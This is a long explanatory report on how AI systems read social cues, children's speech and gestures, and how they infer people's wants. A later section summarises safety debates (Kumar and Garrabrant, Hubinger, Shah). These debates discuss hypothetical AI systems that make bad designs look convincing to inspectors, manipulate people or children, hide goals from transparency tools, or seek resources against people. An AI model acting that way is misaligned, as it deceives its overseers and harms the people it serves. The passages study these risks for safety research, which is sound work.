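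In *SafeGesture* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named 98.4% of hand gestures correctly but chose the right safety response to them only 53.3% of the time. Telling the models in words which gesture it was raised their scores by at most 3.2 points, so recognising the gesture was not the main difficulty. *SafeGesture* also reports results for rules that guess from how common each answer is, without any model, and describes that comparison as the most limiting one for these systems. Some of the 53.3% may therefore not reflect understanding. The difference between recognising a gesture and responding correctly also matters for a driverless car that has to obey a police officer's hand signals.

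Whether a series of pointing gestures is harder to interpret than a single one depends on the model. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) tested models on video from the viewpoint of the person pointing. GPT-5 was right 75.6% of the time about a single gesture and 53.6% of the time when it had to follow several in order. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.7% on single gestures and 67.9% on sequences.

A cue's size and duration may matter as much as its visibility. Models do well with a whole-body action or a held gesture, especially when words accompany it, and badly with a small detail such as the angle of the eyes. Timing may be hard partly because the right moment to speak often depends on a short pause or a glance. But SafeGesture shows that perceiving a cue clearly is not always enough, and the robot study does not establish whether its models missed the cues or misjudged what they meant.

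### What recorded clips leave out

A multiple-choice question about timing makes the task easier by showing the model when a decision is needed and listing the possible responses. A live assistant has to notice the right moment itself and stay silent the rest of the time. It also cannot see what happens next, whereas a model given a whole clip sometimes can.

*InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these live decisions on 812 videos. In one task, the system had to announce when water boiled but stay silent while it simmered. Software prompted each ordinary model once a second to decide whether to speak. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.8 out of 100 for speaking on time, but only 10.9 for avoiding unnecessary remarks. JoyAI-VL, built for real-time use, spoke during 90% of the videos in which the target event never happened.

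Scores on whole videos were a poor guide to live behaviour. When the models could see the entire video before saying when they would respond, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 27.2 overall and Gemma-3n scored 16.1. When they received the video as it happened, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 18.7 and Gemma-3n scored 27.8.

The strongest systems score higher than people on this test, but only if the time they take to decide isn't counted. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which could use software tools before each decision, scored 59.1 overall, compared with 53.6 for volunteers who watched the videos live. Such agents needed about half a minute for each decision, which is probably longer than a person would wait for an answer.

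Song and colleagues tested events in a scene, such as boiling water or a goal, rather than social cues. Conversation is also harder because people react to the system, which no recording can reproduce. If a robot interrupts a child who is working out a sum, the child may lose track, get annoyed or start relying on the robot for the next one. Tests with live speech come a little closer to real conversation. In *OmniInteract* (2026), four models struggled to keep watching for an event over a long period and to resume an earlier answer after an interruption. *DIVE* (2026) gives separate scores for what a system says, whether it should have joined in and when it did so, which makes it easier to tell a bad answer from a badly timed one.

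### Do faces reveal emotions?

The robot study checked predictions against what people did. Tests of emotion usually lack such a check. In PsycheMME, Social Genome and the Johns Hopkins study, people who watched the recordings decided which answers about feelings were correct, and nobody asked the people recorded how they felt. If observers tend to misread a certain expression, a model that agrees with them will score well and still be wrong.

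Psychologists disagree about how often this happens. Paul Ekman argued from the 1960s that a few basic emotions, including anger, fear and joy, have characteristic expressions that people everywhere make and recognise. In experiments in Papua New Guinea, he and Wallace Friesen found that people with little contact with outsiders mostly matched photographs of faces to emotional stories as Westerners did.

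Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged this view in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people express the same emotion in very different ways, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. Angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A system that detected anger from scowls would therefore miss most instances of anger, and how many of its detections were correct would depend on how often people scowl for other reasons.

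Alan Cowen and colleagues found evidence of more regularity in a 2021 *Nature* study that used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as at weddings or during fireworks. But the software had learned to label expressions from human ratings, and the study didn't measure what people felt in those situations, where a wedding guest, for example, may smile throughout while feeling miserable.

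These findings are compatible, because a link can be clear across millions of videos and still be too weak to reveal what one person feels. A sharper camera would help software recognise a scowl, but to tell whether the person was angry or thinking hard, the software would also need to know what they were doing, what they had just said and how they usually look. Such doubts are one reason the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes.

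## Why do these gaps arise?

Speech recognition works badly for children largely because it is trained on too few recordings of them. Training the same software on more children's speech roughly halves its errors. But software also misreads adults, even though most of the training data comes from them. Researchers have suggested four causes: captions leave out what everyone can see, video models make little use of where people stand and which way they face, developers train models for the wrong objective, and models match patterns of movement without inferring the goals behind them. The evidence for these four causes comes from small tests, mostly of models that newer ones have since surpassed.

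### Too few children in the data

A program learns from examples, so it tends to do worse on people who look, move or sound unlike most of those examples. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (2026) notes that babies have shorter limbs and much larger heads for their size than adults do, and that they bend their legs over their chests, a pose that is rare in large collections of adult pictures. In *ChildPlay* (2023), a dataset made to study children's gaze, 45% of the points people look at are on another person, compared with 81% in an older gaze dataset. A program trained on the older dataset might therefore predict that a child is looking at a person when the child is looking at a toy.

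Children made up 1.6% to 4.9% of the pedestrians in each of the four driving datasets that Li and colleagues labelled. These figures come from test pictures, but the share in the matching training pictures is probably similar. Three-dimensional recordings of children are even scarcer. *Anny-Fit* (2026) identifies only one dataset of real recordings that gives accurate 3D body positions for anyone but adults, and uses the five sequences in it that include a toddler. The toddler is so short that they are out of view of many of the cameras for much of the time.

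Privacy rules are one reason for the shortage. According to *Synthetic-Child* (Zeng, 2026), children cannot give informed consent on their own, and ethics boards set strict conditions for recording them. *Large image datasets* (2020) cites the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which sets conditions for a child's consent to online services and states that children "merit specific protection with regard to their personal data". Children still appear in the data despite such rules. The same paper found pictures of infants and children in 30 categories of a large image collection, including "bubble", "seat belt" and "screwdriver", but a label like "bubble" doesn't indicate that a picture shows a child. Even when researchers do record and label children, privacy and ethics rules keep most of the resulting datasets unpublished, according to *ChildPlay*.

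Zeng tried to avoid the problem by generating 11,900 artificial pictures of children sitting at desks. Training on them raised a posture program's average precision from 58.7 to 71.2 out of 100 on about 300 pictures of real children. Zeng didn't train a second version on artificial adults at desks, so some of the gain may come from learning desk postures rather than children's bodies.

### Children's speech

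Speech recognition offers the best test of the scarcity explanation, because researchers have measured the same program before and after training it on children's speech. *CHILDES-Aligned* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main English collections of such speech. One has 9 hours of sentences read aloud, another has about 75 hours, and a third has 393 hours, only about half of them transcribed. Zheng and colleagues added 413 hours from CHILDES, an archive of conversations between children and adults. Those recordings already had transcripts, but the timings were too unreliable to match the words to the sound. The shortage is therefore partly a lack of usable transcripts.

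Researchers usually measure transcription errors by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. It can exceed 100%. In *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz give the example of a child who said "firetruck", which the program transcribed as "why do not you wear", an error rate of 500%.

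Estimates of the gap in speech recognition accuracy between children and adults vary widely. Flasterstein and colleagues, who ran a competition to improve children's speech recognition, put the error rates of leading programs at 40 to 80% for children and below 10% for adults. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* gives 11 to 18% for children and as little as 5% for adults. Much of the difference between these estimates probably comes from the choice of recordings, since a ten-year-old reading aloud in a quiet room is far easier to transcribe than a three-year-old in a noisy class.

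In *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, Jialu Li (2026) kept Nvidia's speech recognition program Parakeet fixed and added trainable modules about 1% of its size. Li trained these modules on 288 hours of speech from almost 3,000 children, and the overall error rate fell from 23.8% to 12.5%.

| Age | Hours of training speech | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
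| 3–4 | 27 | 58% | about 37% |
| 5–7 | 72 | 34% | about 15% |
| 8–11 | 180 | 15% | about 9% |
| 12 and over | 6 | 41% | about 5% |

Parakeet's design did not change, so the design was not what held it back. But the oldest group's results show that the gain did not all come from training on more children's speech. Six hours of speech cut that group's error rate by almost nine-tenths, although teenagers' voices are the closest to adults'. Their recordings were all single words, which Parakeet probably handled badly whoever was speaking. Some of the improvement in the younger groups may also come from learning the kind of recording used in the test. Gains seem to be smaller on unfamiliar recordings. When Zheng and colleagues trained speech programs on their data and tested them on four other collections, the average error rate fell by a fifth at most.

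Even after training, programs make many mistakes with the youngest children. The best open model from the competition described in DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* has an error rate of 31% at ages 3 to 4 and 5% at 12 and over. Li had much less speech from 3- and 4-year-olds than from 8- to 11-year-olds, but the younger children's speech is also harder to understand. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) sorts the possible causes of error into the child's vocal anatomy, the child's pronunciation skills, and outside factors such as background noise and difficult words. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports that, among children assessed for autism, error rates were higher for those with more severe symptoms, but about the same above and below the age of eight when symptoms were equally severe. More recordings can teach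 a program that many small children say "wabbit", but they help less with a child whose pronunciation changes from one sentence to the next.

Training on children's sounds doesn't help with every task. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared BabyHuBERT, a model trained mainly on recordings of children, with WavLM, which was trained on adult speech. BabyHuBERT was better at sorting infants' sounds into categories such as crying, laughing and babble, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.49, but WavLM was better at recognising emotions in children's speech, with 0.89 against 0.67. The researchers let WavLM's internal processing adapt to each task and kept BabyHuBERT's fixed. This advantage may account for some of WavLM's lead on emotion, and it makes BabyHuBERT's lead on infant sounds more convincing.

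### What captions leave out

Vision-language models learn largely from captioned pictures, and people who write captions leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. Someone who posts a picture of a crowd writes that they are at the game, without counting the 37 people in it. A parent's picture of the school gate might say "first day back", but not that one girl is looking across the road at her friend.

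Stories and news reports have a related problem, because their writers usually know what happened next. A witness writes that the girl ran into the road, and may leave out that a second earlier she was standing at the kerb with her weight on one foot. A self-driving car needs to recognise such cues before the person moves, and so does a robot that offers things to passers-by.

Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of two billion web pictures with captions, and estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe where one thing is relative to another and 0.2% describe what came before or after. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The people who commission captions sometimes make this worse. The instructions for COCO, a widely used picture collection, told writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

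The researchers then asked people to caption 100 pictures under different instructions. With COCO's instructions, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something that happened before or after the scene, and 2 mentioned something absent from the picture. When the researchers asked for these details, the numbers rose to 44 and 52, so people can evidently supply them on request.

To test whether such data help a model, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to only 50.7%. The difference between the two results is about 19 of the 507 test questions.

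Neither experiment involved social cues, but it is reasonable to infer that captions also omit glances and pauses. This would help explain why models read gaze badly but name actions well, since captions usually mention actions. Reporting bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because video models that learn without captions also fall short of people's social judgements.

### Where people stand and which way they face

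A model can learn to label a video "cooking" from pans and steam without detecting that the two cooks have their backs to each other. Qin and Isik tested whether vision models lack this kind of spatial information, using the same 250 silent clips as the earlier Johns Hopkins study. Their software estimated the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body, such as elbows and knees, and averaged them over each three-second clip. A simple formula then predicted people's ratings of the clip from these positions alone.

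The body points beat most of the 350-plus vision models on all five ratings. They beat 99% of the models at predicting whether two people faced each other, and 98% at predicting whether the two were acting together. Only the advantage on facing was statistically significant.

Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 numbers for each clip to 12, which gave each person's position and the direction they faced. The correlation with people's ratings fell by only 0.03 on average. Removing depth, so that the numbers described positions on a flat picture, lowered the correlation by 0.29. Two people who overlap in a picture may be touching or ten metres apart, and without depth the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

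| Rating | Average gain in correlation from adding the 12 numbers | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | 0.29 | 99% |
| Communicating | 0.15 | 92% |
| Distance between people | 0.08 | 87% |
| Acting together | 0.08 | 66% |
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 92% |

As in the earlier study, the formula may have missed information in the models that another method might recover. Qin and Isik also tested the internal numbers from which the program 4D Humans computes the body points. Even with these, the formula did worse than with the average vision model.

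The study also has little bearing on timing. The 12 numbers are averages over the whole clip, so they contain no movement, but they still predict the ratings well. This suggests that people can judge whether two people are interacting mostly from how the two are positioned. Judging when to interrupt them depends on moment-to-moment changes, which averaging removes.

### Training on people's judgements

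Models may also take in enough information but learn to organise it for the wrong purpose. Two friends boxing for fun and two strangers fighting move in much the same way, so training a model to label actions can lead it to group them together. Most people would group the friends with other people who are enjoying themselves.

Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, used people's groupings as the training target. They showed 245 volunteers sets of three clips and asked which was the odd one out, which gave them 49,484 judgements of the same 250 clips. A video model represents each clip as a list of numbers, and the researchers measured the distance *d* between two lists. If people chose clip *k* as the odd one out and so paired *i* with *j*, the training penalty was

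penalty = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

The training moves the clips until *i* is closer to *j* than to *k* by at least 0.2, at which point the penalty is zero. A second part of the training made the distances among larger sets of clips follow the overall pattern of people's judgements. The method changed less than 2% of each model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The researchers tested the models on 50 clips that they had kept out of training. The distances between clips in V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, explained 8.6% of the variation in how similar people found the clips before the training and 17.2% afterwards. Because people's judgements were inconsistent, any model could be expected to explain at most about 21%. The best language model, which received written captions instead of video, explained 13.4%.

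The training target affected the results. A smaller video model explained 12.3% when trained to copy the language model's groupings and 16.5% when trained on people's judgements. Training on people's judgements also left the models' ability to recognise actions intact.

These results suggest that action labels are not the main problem. V-JEPA 2 learned without labels, by predicting missing parts of about a million hours of video. Before the extra training, it did worse than X3D-M, an older model trained to label actions. Neither kind of training rewards a model for grouping scenes as people do.

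The volunteers, whose average age was 19.5, were students at a US university, and all the clips came from one collection. The models also learned what observers see in a scene, so they would learn any misreading that observers share.

### Working back from movement to goals

People watching two triangles move around a screen readily say that one is chasing the other. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that viewers do this by imagining what each shape might want, picturing how it would then move, and comparing the result with what they see. A model that only matches visual patterns would skip these steps.

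The researchers built a program called SIMPLE that follows them explicitly. It starts with 15 guesses, each of which specifies what both figures want, whether they are helping or hindering each other, and how strong they are. For each guess, it plans the figures' actions and simulates the resulting movements, including collisions. It then revises the guesses where the simulation departs most from the animation, and repeats this six times. The probability of a guess *h*, given the observed movement *s*, follows Bayes' rule:

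P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) × P(h)

P(h) is how likely the guess was beforehand. P(s | h) shrinks as the simulated and observed movements grow further apart.

Ying and colleagues tested SIMPLE and 200 people on 100 animations of two figures moving among walls and objects. People picked the correct goal from 36 options in 78% of cases, and correctly judged the figures' relationship as friendly, neutral or hostile in 89%. SIMPLE was the most accurate of the programs tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's on relationships, or on goals in three of the four types of scene. It did worse in the fourth type, where both figures wanted the same object in different places, identifying 59% of the goals compared with people's 76%.

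Such scenes also show how matching patterns can mislead. In a tug of war, two figures hold the same object and move together, much as if they were carrying it. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on the animations, got the relationship wrong in every such scene, often classifying the rivals as partners. SIMPLE got 91% right, because two figures with a shared destination would not jerk the object back and forth.

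However, SIMPLE had large advantages over Gemini. It received the exact positions of the figures, while Gemini had to work from the video. The researchers also appear to have made the animations with the same planner and physics program that SIMPLE uses. If so, SIMPLE was reconstructing the settings of a program it already contained. Nobody has such a program for a real scene like a school gate.

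A model can also judge relationships without simulating anything. Garcia and Isik tested their tuned version of V-JEPA 2.1 on animations from the same set, after fitting a simple classifier to 400 of them. The tuned model judged 81% of the relationships correctly, up from 55% before the tuning. The case for simulation is stronger for goals. A version of SIMPLE without physics identified only 35% of the goals in scenes where the figures ignored each other, although it judged their relationships well. Knowing whether a figure is strong enough to move a ball helps a model work out where the figure means to push it.

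### The same gesture in another country

A model may perceive a person's behaviour perfectly and still misunderstand it, because the meaning depends on where the behaviour occurs and who is involved. A nod traditionally means "no" in Bulgaria. Strangers stand closer together in some countries than in others. French has two words for "you", and the familiar one can be affectionate or rude depending on who says it to whom.

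Training tends to favour the most common meaning. If a nod means "yes" in 98% of a model's examples, a model that always reads it as "yes" will be right 98% of the time but wrong whenever a nod means something else. Collecting more examples from more places does add some new information. Kamath and colleagues cite research showing that people from different cultures mention different things when they describe the same picture.

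Adding captions from other languages did not by itself fix the omissions that Kamath and colleagues studied. They tested a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, whose training data included captions translated into English. It scored 27.4% on spatial relations, compared with 30.6% for the version trained on English captions, and 51.5% compared with 58.5% on what came before or after an event. It did better only on negation, scoring 15.5% compared with 11.5%, but this was still below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. They didn't test gestures, but people would have no reason to explain a gesture that everyone in their country understands.

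In *Taming Cultural Fractals*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh object more fundamentally to treating culture as a matter of adding data. Developers usually represent culture by nationality, ethnicity or language, then check whether a model gives the expected answer for each group. But people from the same country follow different customs at work and at home, and they learn these mostly by living among others. The paper borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's comparison of a wink with a twitch. The eyelid moves the same way in both, so even a close-up of the eye can't distinguish them. An observer has to know what the people involved have been saying and what they know about each other.

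The argument works well against tables that give each gesture one meaning per country, but less well against data in general, because Orlowski and colleagues themselves recommend interviews, fieldwork and feedback from trained raters, which all produce richer data. They set the modest standard that a system should aim to cope about as well as an average person in a defined setting, such as Indonesian business culture, rather than master every culture. They report no experiment showing that their approach would achieve this.

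### What more data would fix

More data would help most with children's speech. According to Flasterstein and colleagues, the best competition entries cost an estimated $50 to $250 each in computing. The expensive part is recording and transcribing the children who are hardest to understand. A larger model does not replace this data. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* reports that the large version of OpenAI's Whisper made fewer errors than the small version on both children's and adults' speech, but errors remained much more common on children's.

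For learning what captions omit, the kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount. The five sizes of CLIP that Kamath and colleagues tested scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on spatial relations, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and larger versions didn't consistently score higher. On the same test, Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3%, while the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7%. The weakness is therefore not inherent to vision-language models, but outsiders can't tell whether better captions or some other change made the difference, because Qwen2-VL's developers haven't published its training data.

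Models may not need a new design to make the social judgements in the Johns Hopkins clips either. Garcia and Isik closed most of the gap by adjusting a small part of existing models, which suggests that the models already contained much of the information they needed. Training seems less likely to fix timing, because timing was the one ability that Hu and colleagues' training did not improve.

The case for a different design is strongest for inferring goals, but SIMPLE is too slow for a car or a robot because it runs many simulations for each scene. Ying and colleagues suggest training a fast neural network to imitate SIMPLE's answers. If that worked, SIMPLE would in effect become a source of training data, and the finished system might look much like today's models.

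Some failures occur because a system's input leaves out information it needs, such as when it receives a transcript without the voice or only one still per second. Training can't correct these failures, so the developer has to supply the sound or the missing frames. Cultural differences are partly the same problem. A nod can mean "yes" from one passenger and "no" from another, and a system that lacks the information to tell which is meant has to ask.

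## Would an AI that knows little about people be safer?

An AI that knows little about people might be safer if it worked only on problems such as physics or engineering, because it would find it harder to deceive people if it had never learned how they think. But a self-driving car, chatbot or robot that deals with children has to predict what they will do, and without that ability it will take a child's "yes" at face value. Learning what people want by watching them doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same behaviour can mean different things in a child and an adult.

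A human model is a system's internal representation of how people think, choose and behave. The debate over whether to build them is mostly about future systems far more capable than a robotaxi, and it rests more on arguments than on experiments.

### The case for leaving people out

Much AI safety research tries to make a system learn people's preferences from what they say, do and approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant called for more work on powerful systems that would know as little about people as possible.

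Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of humans. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transport network, and inspectors approve the design. If the AI knows about transport but not about inspectors, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it also knows what inspectors like, the design may have passed because it looks good to them. They compare this to a pupil who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the pupil knows.

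Inspectors' approval can become much less reliable if an AI learns to make bad designs look convincing. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good (0.9 ÷ 1.1). If the AI learns to get 80% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

Leaving out the human model does not remove this problem entirely. Engineers who reject a strange design will adjust the system and try again, and after enough attempts they may end up with a system whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when engineers revise the system, not throughout its training.

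They also argue that mistakes in building a system that knows little about people would do less damage. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the goal, a system built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but a system built to satisfy people might try to make them miserable. And if a powerful system cared about people's wishes, criminals could extort it by threatening those people.

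Manipulation is a similar risk, and it requires a system to anticipate what people will overlook and how they will react. A system with an accurate model of people can already do this, so a fairly small fault in its goals could lead it to exploit them. A system that had never learned about people would have to do so before it could manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant's last two reasons are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only slightly to this risk.

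### A system trained only on science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes an AI that would know little about people, called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

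An AI that knows little about people could still be very valuable, for example by working out how proteins fold or helping to cure diseases. However, Hubinger expects that the best possible problem-solver would probably develop goals that conflict with people's, so the proposal relies on the transparency tools to detect those goals. Even a system that reasoned only about science might build another whose reasoning was not limited to science.

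STEM AI would also not help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. Its discoveries could therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggests the system might work on copying human brains into computers so that the copies could help with safety research, but is unsure whether this is possible or would help.

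### What human oversight would lose

Garrabrant later debated the idea with Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. In the transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant gives a reason that the earlier essay left out. He thought that with enough research, inspectors might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of their telling whether a system that reasons about people is helping or manipulating them. A ban on all reasoning about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

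Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but was more optimistic about spotting it. Shah also thought that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. A system that sells things has to understand customers no matter how its developers train it, while one that does physics can largely ignore people.

Garrabrant replied that the feedback matters too. If people check only whether an answer is correct, their feedback need not reveal much about them. If they also judge the reasoning behind it, the system learns what kind of reasoning people approve of. Shah accepted this, and guessed that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people but a sales system only 1% more. (Shah said that the ten was made up.)

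Judging a system's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it going wrong, and keeping information about people out of the system makes this harder. A system that had to discover for itself how to reason might do so in ways that nobody understood. Garrabrant accepted this, but considered it a different kind of risk from manipulation. He did not know which risk was greater, so he wanted researchers to explore both approaches. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work.

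Shah also argued that a system's ignorance of people would stop protecting them if the system became capable enough. A system that was slightly more intelligent than people but knew nothing about them would probably fail to carry out a plot against them. A far more intelligent one might start studying the outside world to get more resources, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

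Shah said both of them expected a science-only system to fail. They disagreed mainly about whether human oversight would do better, and no experiment has settled that. Shah did support one modest version of the idea, which is to direct AI towards fields like physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

### When a child says yes

None of this helps a system that has to act among people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that a system operating directly in the real world will probably need a model of humans, and that even a transport network is hard to design without one, because people have to use it. A driverless car that could not predict pedestrians might stop for everyone it detected, but it would hardly move in a busy street.

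Suppose a household robot understands physics very well but has no model of people. Its instructions are to suggest activities and go ahead if the person agrees. It asks a five-year-old if she wants to go swimming, she says yes, and it unlocks the gate to the pool.

The robot could calculate the depth of the water to the millimetre, but it cannot infer that a five-year-old may want to swim without considering whether she can, or that she may agree to anything a large machine suggests. An adult's yes would have been fairly good evidence that the adult could swim. The robot has not deceived the girl, so a ban on manipulation would not have protected her.

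The robot's designer could make it require a code that only the parents know before it opens the gate. The robot would then not need a model of humans to keep the gate shut, because the designer has already thought about what five-year-olds do. But the designer would have to foresee every such danger, and the next day the girl might accept a ride on the lawnmower. Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the difficulties of their proposal, since written instructions usually leave out something that people care about.

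With a model of human behaviour, the robot would know that the girl's yes means little. It could also know how to get her to say yes, perhaps by mentioning that her brother is allowed to swim. If the designer had rewarded the robot each time someone accepted its suggestion, this knowledge would make it more dangerous.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all. Today's chatbots do neither, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including plenty about how to persuade people, but can still mistake a child for an adult or speak at the wrong moment.

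### The same step off the kerb

A robot can learn what people want by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method usually assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes, but children also make systematic ones, such as judging a gap in traffic by a car's distance and not its speed.

Suppose an adult and a child each step off the kerb when a car is 40 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h. Let *b* be the benefit to them of crossing now instead of waiting, *c* the harm of being hit, and *q* the chance of being hit as they see it. Someone who weighs these sensibly will cross if

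b > q × c

If the adult takes the speed into account and puts the risk of being hit at 20%, stepping out shows that crossing now is worth more to them than a fifth of the harm of being hit. The adult must have a very urgent reason, such as a toddler in the road. If the child goes by distance alone and puts the risk at 1%, crossing only has to be worth more to her than a hundredth of that harm, so she may just want to say hello to a friend.

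A system that mistook the child for an adult would conclude that she had knowingly accepted a one-in-five chance of being hit. It would infer that she urgently needed to cross or did not much mind being hit, and a robot that tried to respect her wishes might let her cross.

There are stranger explanations that fit the same step equally well.

| How the person decides | What stepping out shows |
|---|---|
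| Weighs the risk and puts it at 20% | Crossing now is worth more than a fifth of the harm |
| Weighs the risk and puts it at 1% | Crossing now is worth more than a hundredth of the harm |
| Puts the risk at 20% and always picks the worse option | Crossing now is worth less than a fifth of the harm |
| Steps out regardless of what they want | Nothing |

Nobody would take the last two rows seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot rule out explanations like these. They describe a person by two things. The reward function *R* gives a score to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is the policy π, so

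p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner *p* and the wants *R*. But for any behaviour and any set of wants, there is a planner that connects them. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the wants are, as in the last row of the table. Watching the person for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

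When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for "this person wants nothing and just does the behaviour π" is barely longer than a program for π, and no explanation of π can be much shorter than the program for π.

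Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. Let −*p* be a planner that reverses whatever wants it receives and then acts as *p* would. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. A realistic explanation must state which biases the person has and how strong each one is, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it.

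People still understand one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not get from observation alone. In this example, one such assumption is that children do not want cars to hit them. These assumptions are not the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

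Asking the child what she wants does not entirely avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone still has to assume that she understood the question and is telling the truth. A language model probably learns many normative assumptions from its training text, in which people often explain why others acted as they did. But its developers have to decide whether to trust those explanations, and they cannot settle that from the text alone.

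Machines may still be able to learn what people want despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few good assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. For a system that encounters children, one of these assumptions must cover how people of different ages make decisions. If the system gets someone's age wrong, it will apply the wrong assumption and can misread behaviour it has observed perfectly.

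Even a system that is right about what people want and the mistakes they make can pose a problem, because it can often serve their wishes better by taking the choice away from them. It is right to grab a child's hand at the kerb, but most people would object if a robot stopped an adult from going climbing. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

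### Raising an AI like a child

Children seem to acquire many of these assumptions as they grow up, which suggests raising an AI among people too. The psychologist Alison Gopnik advises researchers who want AI systems to share human goals to learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, who face a similar problem with children.

Scott Viteri makes the strongest claim for upbringing in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI is shaped more by its training data and training procedure than by its hardware or design. Viteri reasons that few kinds of mind work well, so capable minds should come to resemble one another. For example, different image classifiers all develop internal detectors for curves. Viteri expects values to converge too, because they are built from concepts.

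Viteri imagines a species of octopus that invents modern AI. To get that far, the octopuses would have to make computer chips, run supply chains around the world and cooperate in ever larger groups. Viteri thinks this would give them values reasonably close to ours, since human moral progress has also involved caring about ever larger groups.

However, Viteri does not expect this process to make AI safe in time. An AI could become clever enough to kill people long before it became wise enough not to, so researchers have to act as good parents in the meantime. Viteri also admits that the argument has a gap, because a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well without having human values.

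Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, objected in the discussion below the essay that upbringing works on children because of what is already in their brains. Most children don't have to be forced to play together, because they already want to. Byrnes imagined a chess program that wanders around a loving family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It would have the same home as a child but learn only chess.

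Byrnes also pointed out that a program trained to predict what people say would learn to say "I'm hungry" when other people would say it, not when it needed anything itself. Viteri replied that programmers have to put something in, but that it can be quite little. In one proposed design, language models would learn by exchanging messages and would stop talking to any model that was dishonest. Viteri thus concedes much of Byrnes's point, because the result would depend on what the programmers put in as well as on the upbringing.

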